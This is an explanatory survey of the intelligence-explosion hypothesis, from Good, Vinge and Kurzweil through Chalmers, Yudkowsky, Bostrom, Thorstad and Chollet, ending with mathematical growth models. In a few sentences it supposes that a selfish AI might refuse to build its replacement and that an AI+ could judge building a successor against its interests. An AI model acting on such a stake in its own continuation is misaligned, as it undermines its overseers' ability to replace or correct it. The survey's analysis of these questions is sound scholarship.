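# The intelligence explosion and the growth of machine intelligence after the singularity

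## What an intelligence explosion is and where the idea came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, in which years of advances happen in months or less. Building AI systems takes intelligence, so a sufficiently able AI system could help build a better one, which could help even more. People disagree about whether this feedback loop would keep accelerating progress, and about how fast and how far progress would go. Some economists reserve the term for a stricter case, in which a mathematical measure of AI capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

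The phrase often appears alongside "technological singularity", a broader term for a point in history at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after. An intelligence explosion is one way of reaching such a point, though writers have imagined others.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would surpass people at it and "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent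 machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations leave out this condition.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) spells out that the process repeats, which Good left implicit. The first system designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including designing AI. In his passage, Good doesn't say how fast this sequence would proceed or why each step should be as large as the one before.

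Three years earlier, Good (1962) had sketched a route to such a machine in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a note to the essay, Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". The word thus originally described progress that was fast by historical standards, without implying that it would be infinite. Good also foresaw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting the machine improve itself, for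 example by growing larger.

Good's dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the earlier essay, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was closer on the design, since he expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

### Vinge's horizon

Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, widened the subject from one machine to any technology that produces greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four routes:

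- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware. Because hardware had improved steadily, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also held that if the event was possible, competition would make it inevitable.

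Vinge's other main claim was that people's ability to predict the future would break down. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which tests changes in the world itself. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such trials much faster still would be about as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals. He called the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said science-fiction writers had noticed the effect first, when their careful attempts to extrapolate technology ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

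Vinge distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which is better in some further way that is hard to specify. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight. He thought that most speculation assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow the singularity.

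Vinge noted an earlier use of the word "singularity," quoting the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence. He also wrote that if no singularity came, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware.

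### Kurzweil's merger

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He describes the singularity as a period when technology changes so quickly and deeply that human life is "irreversibly transformed". In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article for the magazine *The Futurist*, he argued that the pace of change has been rising throughout history, by his estimate doubling every decade. This makes even the recent past a poor guide to the future, he argued, although most people expect change to continue at the pace they remember.

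Kurzweil expected three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and considered AI the most important part of the robotics revolution. He predicted that AI would match human thought around 2029. He put the capacity of a human brain at about 10^16 calculations per second and that of all human brains together at about 10^26. He didn't expect either figure to grow much, but he expected machine capacity to grow exponentially and vastly exceed biological intelligence by the mid-2040s. Meanwhile, microscopic robots in the bloodstream would connect human neurons to computers.

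Here Kurzweil differs from Good, who argued that machines would leave people behind. Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge, and he counts the machine part as human because human civilisation produced it. He also differs from Vinge. In *We are entering the singularity*, Kurzweil (2020) describes life beyond the singularity while acknowledging the view that nobody can.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

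By the 2000s, people were using the word "singularity" for several different ideas. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools and described a core claim and a strong claim for each.

The accelerating-change school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up because it feeds on itself. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which make it possible to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what smarter minds will do requires being as smart as they are, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would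 require playing at its level. The intelligence-explosion school, to which Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence can lead to further improvements. Its strong claim is that this feedback would behave like a nuclear chain reaction, rapidly producing superintelligence before reaching physical limits.

The core claims support one another, but their stronger versions conflict. A forecast that extends today's curve of chip performance to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event horizon claim that no one can predict what happens after that point. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because progress would no longer continue at the pace set by human engineers.

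Accelerating change, unpredictability and an intelligence explosion could each occur without the other two, as three versions of an imagined laboratory show. In the first, the human staff double their rate of discovery every decade because their instruments keep improving, but they never build anything cleverer than themselves. This is accelerating change alone. In the second, the laboratory works at a constant pace for a century and then builds a single machine cleverer than any person. Its successor will take another century because nobody can hurry the necessary experiments. No one can predict what the machine will think of, but progress hasn't accelerated and there has been no runaway cycle of self-improvement. In the third, after the same century of steady work, the laboratory's machines redesign one another for a month, far surpass their makers and stop when they have got all they can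 out of the available chips. The engineers had calculated that limit beforehand and knew what task the machines would pursue, so they could foresee the broad result, much as a spectator can foresee that Deep Blue will win without foreseeing its moves. This is an intelligence explosion without a long period of acceleration before it or a total failure of prediction afterward.

According to the introductory website AISafety.info, people use the word inconsistently, and researchers who work on aligning AI with human aims now seldom use it. Recent work concentrates on the third meaning and starts from how laboratories actually build AI.

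### Training, inference and experiments

A current AI system is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In training, the developer runs the network on enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The final training run produces the weights that the developer releases. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. A developer can run as many copies of a model at once as its chips allow.

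Researchers run experiments before a final training run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. AI can take part in all four. For example, it can write code and predict which of two research ideas will score better on a test, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

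AI developers use computing power, or compute, to train models, to run them (called inference) and to test ideas in experiments. An AI system that does research needs both inference compute, to think and write code, and experimental compute, to find out whether its ideas work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only about 10% on final training runs.

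Much of this experimenting aims to improve algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Their benchmark is GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. Most estimates for AI in general are between threefold and tenfold a year. At a threefold yearly improvement, a model that took 9,000 chips to train two years ago takes 1,000 today. A developer can train the same model with fewer chips or use all 9,000 to train a stronger one.

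The second choice makes the loop possible because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips, and that model helps find even better algorithms.

### Recursive self-improvement and its threshold

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which contribute more in turn, with or without human help. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's early writing on the subject counted improvement as recursive only if the system increased its capacity to improve, in addition to getting better at its tasks. A chess program that learns to play better chess does not qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from human-level to superhuman AI, treats "self" as purely structural, meaning that AI contributes to making AI and no single system needs to rewrite itself.

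Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ. Ord's covers everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, including loops that fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". The two can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

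The threshold of self-improvement is the level of ability at which the loop becomes strong enough to speed itself up. Yudkowsky's chain reaction gives the picture: above the threshold, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns the picture into a formula for what he calls a reproduction number:

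R = χa / σ

Here a is the gain in research productivity that a small rise in AI capability could bring. The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that gain that remains after testing, review and deployment. The divisor σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Improvements amplify one another when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

If each improvement raises a laboratory's research output by 10% and each new improvement takes 5% more work than the last, R is about 2, and the wait for the next one is roughly 5% shorter. If each takes 20% more work, R is about one half, and the wait is roughly 9% longer. If slow human review wastes half of every gain in the first case, R falls to about 1 and the acceleration disappears, although the AI is as intelligent as before. Burtsev concludes that the threshold need not lie at any particular level of intelligence. The same model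 could be above it in one laboratory and below it in another.

### Three claims that people often run together

The weakest claim, that AI helps to build AI, is plainly true. Ord traces examples back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better ways to train neural networks.

"AI research is fully automated" is a much stronger claim, which Cunningham and colleagues split into two parts. Research is automatable once AI can independently make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. It becomes automated only when laboratories hand the work over to AI, which regulation or slow adoption could delay.

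"Progress accelerates by itself" means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. This depends on how strong the loop is, and full automation does not guarantee it. In the laboratory where each improvement takes 20% more work, progress slows down even if no human works there. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably" on the same grounds, since an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some scarce input holds the loop back. Acceleration does not require full automation either. A fixed number of people could keep choosing the experiments while AI did enough of the rest to push R above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from an intelligence explosion in their strict sense, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. Progress could keep speeding up forever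 without this happening.

The speed of progress alone is not enough to tell which of these claims is true. A laboratory that doubles its chips and staff every year may advance very quickly even if its feedback loop is weak. Conversely, Burtsev points out that just above the threshold, amplification starts so slowly that an observer could mistake it for ordinary progress.

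## The argument from self-improvement to superintelligence

Good went from one ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke that step into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, uses three terms. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

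1. Unless a "defeater" intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again on that condition.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long if no defeater intervenes.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers commits himself to much less than Vinge or Kurzweil did. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. A critic who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, and wrote about it on the website of the technology-ethics institute IEET, took the word to cover anything that might get in the way, which would make the argument almost empty. Chalmers's definition is narrower because it doesn't count machines' lack of ability to design better ones as a defeater.

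### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, he can set aside the question of whether such a machine would be conscious.

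The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving them doesn't make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain has a similar weakness, since a more exact copy isn't more intelligent. Machine learning does seem extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

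The third premise introduces self-improvement, relying on Good's sequence of machines that each design a better successor. The sequence is sure to reach AI++ only if a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Suppose AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the sequence reaches that level in 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

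Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold for only one kind of system, over enough generations, perhaps a few dozen. His direct evidence for the thesis is thin, though. He observes that Alan Turing was only a little better as a designer than an average person, yet Turing's ability led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes two objections to this example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. Intelligence is also different from design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Both objections are sound, but they leave the proportionality thesis unsupported and do not show that it is false.

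Measuring intelligence in percentages also requires a scale. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to scales that match ordinary judgements of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects the idea of ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence, and notes that predictions of an explosion sometimes rely on it. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends such predictions, arguing that intelligence need only exist in the loose way that most concepts do.

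Chalmers answers more exactly by dropping the notion of intelligence altogether. His argument then requires only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers could create systems that program better still. Any other ability that increases along with programming ability will explode too. Scientific reasoning might be one such ability, but he thinks the capacity for happiness is less likely to be.

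### What could stop the sequence

Chalmers groups the possible obstacles by the part of the argument they would undermine. Structural obstacles would prevent any ability from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation. He considers the first unlikely, because evolution would have had to stop close to the limit by coincidence, and he regards shrinking gains as the most serious of the three. Correlation obstacles arise if some ability grows explosively but the abilities people care about do not rise with it.

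The remaining obstacles are defeaters, which keep an existing ability from being used. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to build more intelligent systems, or a desire to prevent their creation. Governments could forbid the work, and an AI+ could decide that building its own successor was against its interests, as Good had suspected of a selfish machine. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. He accepts that a single AI+ determined to build a greater one would be enough to overcome them if it came first, but otherwise existing AI+ systems might restrain it.

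### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Chalmers asks whether each generation can improve on the last. Yudkowsky (2013) asks in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* how much a mind improves when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI could reinvest by obtaining more computing power, running on faster computers or improving its own algorithms.

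He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. In a nuclear explosion, k might be about 2.3.

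The example separates the return on each round of improvement from the time the round takes, and Yudkowsky says he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. An AI that rewrites its own code or rents more chips completes a round quickly, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. He points out that an investment returning 0.1% an hour is far better than one returning a hundredfold in a year, if the investor can keep reinvesting the gains. Over a year, the hourly gains compound to more than 6,000-fold.

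He gives a scenario for each range of k. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of copies of John von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one would. If k is just above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the world economy as one contributor among billions. An intelligence explosion requires k well above 1 and short rounds.

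Yudkowsky, who argues for an intelligence explosion, expects a self-improving AI either to run out of improvements it can find by itself or to become good enough to find them faster and faster, with few systems staying in between for long. This prediction covers only an AI working without outside help. In a laboratory where people and AI work together, the people can keep finding improvements that the AI could not, so progress could continue steadily for years without the AI becoming good enough to accelerate on its own.

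### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection acted on the brains of human ancestors for millions of years by much the same crude method. If each improvement had been far harder than the last, progress should have slowed, and he finds no sign that it did. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Brain size grew at a steady or slightly rising rate. He would also expect other species to catch up with the leader if difficulty rose steeply. This has happened with poison, which millions of species possess, but not with intelligence.

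If natural selection favoured intelligence more strongly over time, each gain could have been harder for evolution to achieve than the last without this being visible in the fossil record. Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably did intensify, but argues that the mathematics of inheritance limits how much difficulty this could have hidden. A mutation that gives its bearers a reproductive advantage of s (0.03 for a 3% advantage) has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance drops to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations, or roughly 200,000 years for humans. If the benefit of each mutation had kept shrinking, evolution would have almost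 stopped. He allows an exception for competition for mates, which could have rewarded slightly cleverer individuals out of proportion to what their extra intelligence could do.

Evolution improved these brains from outside. A mind that improved itself along the same curve would speed up, because each gain would help produce the next. Humans have never done this. They invented agriculture, science and computers with brains they could not enlarge or rewire. Yudkowsky also expects engineers to find the path easier than evolution did, since they can plan several steps ahead. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, for example, because a partly formed wheel is no use to an animal.

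The fossil record ends at human level, however, and Chalmers's third premise is about what happens above it. Yudkowsky replies that there is no known reason for the difficulty of improvement to rise sharply just past the human level, and that the human mind has plenty of room for improvement. Most people, for example, cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is a fair reason to expect AI+ to be possible, but a weaker reason to expect dozens of further improvements at a steady or rising pace. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too, since high returns over one range of improvement do not guarantee high returns over the next.

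### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put returns and difficulty into one formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. At first, most of the effort comes from people. After a point that Bostrom calls the "crossover", most of it comes from the system itself.

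Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, starts with an intelligence of 1, and has optimisation power always equal to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant at 10, the system's intelligence grows at a rate of 10% a year, doubling about every seven years and reaching 1,000 after 69 years. If recalcitrance is instead always ten times the system's intelligence, it rises as fast as optimisation power. The two increases cancel out, so the system gains 0.1 units a year however intelligent it becomes, taking ten years to reach 2 and almost 10,000 years to reach 1,000. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, analyses both cases in general form and finds exponential growth in the first and no explosion in the second.

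Bostrom also considers a third case, in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In the figures Thorstad reports, the system's intelligence would first double after seven and a half months, reach a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and become infinite at 18 months. These figures assume that outside researchers keep up a constant effort and that the system begins by contributing as much as they do. As evidence for falling recalcitrance, Bostrom combines Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, with advances in software, and supposes that AI systems doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence, and that the effort was far from constant. Doubling chip capacity took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so on these figures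 recalcitrance rose.

Bostrom's other reasons concern possible future developments. Developers could quickly improve the first simulated brain or give an AI far more text or hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think that the gains would be large and lasting enough for an explosion. Bostrom also suggests that superintelligence might require only one more software insight, or that an AI might suddenly become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself. Thorstad says these two suggestions only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

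*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, sets out the argument in ten steps, though its writer doubts that the argument works. One commenter asks why an AI able to read the whole internet would not have done so before reaching human level. Language models support this point, since developers trained them on much of the internet long before they could do research. Unread text is therefore unlikely to give a future system a sudden boost.

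Bostrom expects diminishing returns from better diets, from drugs and eventually from improvements to simulated brains, so Benthall is too harsh in complaining that he never mentions the possibility of rising recalcitrance. But Bostrom's argument needs recalcitrance to stay fairly flat between crossover and superintelligence, and Benthall gives a reason to doubt that. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or obtaining better data. It cannot do better than perfect accuracy or exceed the speed of its hardware, and its only sound way of choosing better starting assumptions is to learn from data. More data has to come from the outside world, at a pace the system does not fully control. The point about data is strong, but the limits on accuracy and speed matter only if AI systems are already near them, and Benthall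 does not estimate how near they are.

### How much growth the hypothesis demands

Thorstad's wider case begins with how much the singularity hypothesis claims. He defines it as the view that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and that this will bring a fundamental break in human history. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most authors therefore assume faster growth, usually hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date.

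Such growth would also have to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model from 1960 it became infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that a few years of rapid growth, even hyperbolic growth, are poor evidence for growth over many orders of magnitude, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. In a working paper, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", but the published article calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

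Yudkowsky would not accept that only one side bears the burden of proof. He writes that each argument for an explosion can be negated to give an argument against one, and that the negations often sound no more plausible. Someone who denies that a self-improving AI would speed up must assume that further improvements get harder fast enough to prevent it, which is also a claim about an unfamiliar process.

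Thorstad's definition fits Bostrom, who thought a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to years was likely. It fits Chalmers less well, because he allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++ and would consider a few dozen gains of 10% enough. An acceleration that compressed ten years of AI progress into one and then faded would be an intelligence explosion in the broad sense, and it could happen even if all of Thorstad's objections are correct.

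### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and limits

Thorstad adds four reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Yudkowsky blames much of the poor performance of human science on the scientists, who spend decades in training, pass on ideas through slow speech and work inside wasteful bureaucracies, whereas a machine could copy its knowledge directly. Thorstad accepts that machines would be better at handling large bodies of knowledge, but he argues that the growing difficulty of finding ideas is a feature of the problem, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

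Thorstad is right that research productivity falls as problems get harder, and as he notes, even many defenders of an explosion build this into their models. But progress can still accelerate if AI adds research capacity faster than the problems get harder. The rate at which problems get harder in drug or chip research may not hold for AI, and researchers have tried to estimate the rate for AI separately.

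Bottlenecks could also limit growth. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast. Building chip factories, mining materials and generating power are obvious candidates for the slow part. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent agent will look for ways round an obstacle, unlike a uranium brick, which does not push back against the rod slowing its reaction. This helps only if a way round exists. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of work into one, so bottlenecks are a stronger argument against growth over many orders of magnitude than against a shorter burst.

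Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a circuit can carry only so much energy before it overheats. Chalmers and Yudkowsky accept that such limits exist but deny that human intelligence is anywhere near the highest level physics allows.

His last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In a survey he cites, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

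This evidence depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown which scale matches the ability to design better AI. This weakens his inference from chess ratings as much as Chalmers's inference from Turing.

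### Chollet's argument from situation

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning software Keras, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argues that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, environment, other people and culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not increase a factory's output. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

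Chollet argues that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He adds that a human brain might not survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any pattern, while the real world is full of regularities that a mind can learn. Humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it. Chollet supported his view with the narrow AI systems of the time, which played Go or sorted images, but today's language models handle a far wider range of tasks.

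Chollet also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve problems in proportion to their scores. Yudkowsky's reply is stronger. He argues that all humans have nearly the same brain, so we can learn little from the differences among them about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. Similarly, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that humans could not build one.

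Chollet's argument holds up better on the question of experience. He says that children who grow up without human culture do not develop normal human abilities, and that it took a whole civilisation thousands of years of accumulating knowledge to produce AI. Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience but denies that it must need a great deal. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game. But a computer can simulate a game of Go perfectly and almost instantly, which it cannot do for a clinical trial or a training run that occupies thousands of chips. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows how fast a machine can learn when it can simulate trials quickly and accurately, but not how much AI research can be done that way.

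Chollet's remaining argument is that self-improving loops already exist. He says that science, military empires and investments all feed on their own growth, but that bottlenecks keep their progress linear or make it level off. Yudkowsky objects that the world economy has grown exponentially. This example refutes Chollet's generalisation but doesn't support an explosion, because Yudkowsky himself classes steady exponential growth as "combustion", with k close to 1. Chollet also says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses in reply that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might be 50 times as fast, with most of the gain lost to waiting for experiments.

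### The premise that carries the most weight

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and the second premise requires only a modest step beyond that. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and in particular on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers said in 2010 that denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his 2010 paper, he called the thesis the key issue and expressed mild disappointment that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

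Thorstad later showed that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had given good evidence that returns stay high over many generations. Yudkowsky's evolutionary evidence is better, but it only covers intelligence up to the human level, and the third premise is about what happens beyond that. Falling productivity in drug and chip research is evidence against the argument, but it only shows that problems get harder for human researchers whose own abilities stay much the same. It doesn't show what would happen if every discovery also improved the researchers.

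## How the shape of growth depends on the feedback loop

If every discovery makes the researchers better but also leaves harder problems behind, progress could speed up, slow down or hold steady. Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion usually combine the two effects in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p measures the net strength of the feedback. If p is 0, progress stays at the same speed however capable AI becomes. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if p is 2, doubling A quadruples it. Ord writes this exponent as r, a letter that studies of research productivity use for a different quantity.

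### Growth below, at and above p = 1

Let A₀ be the starting level and g the initial growth rate, which equals kA₀^(p−1). When p is exactly 1, the solution is A = A₀e^(gt). This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. For any other p, the solution is

A = A₀[1 − (p − 1)gt]^(−1/(p − 1))

When p is below 1, the quantity in square brackets never falls to zero, and A rises more slowly than an exponential. With p = 0.5, for instance, A eventually grows as the square of time. When p is above 1, the quantity in square brackets shrinks to zero, and A becomes infinite at the date

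t* = 1/((p − 1)g)

Suppose capability starts growing at a rate of 50% a year. With p = 1.5, it becomes infinite after 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 years. The table gives capability as a multiple of its starting level.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

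After one year, the three curves are still too close to distinguish with rough measurements. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 14 months and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. With p = 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last.

The date of the singularity is very sensitive to p. At the same initial growth rate, the singularity is 20 years away if p = 1.1 and 200 years away if p = 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, noted that the singularity moves further into the future as the exponent falls towards 1, but disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

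Ord calls any growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, t*, "singular". He isn't sure that anyone working on the subject expects this to really happen. Most expect the equation to stop matching the world before t*, but a model can still be useful if it fits growth over many orders of magnitude until then. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, makes the same point by comparison with physics. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, but physicists still use the theories and take the singularities to mark their limits.

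### The test for singular growth

Feedback need not follow a power of A. In the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), the function f can have any shape, as long as it stays positive so that capability keeps rising. At level A, a small further gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this integral is finite; otherwise, capability stays finite at every date, however fast it rises. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses the same integral to rule out singular growth, through a test known as the Osgood condition. It also compares complicated processes with simple ones. A process that always grows at least as fast as a curve that becomes infinite must become infinite no later than that curve does.

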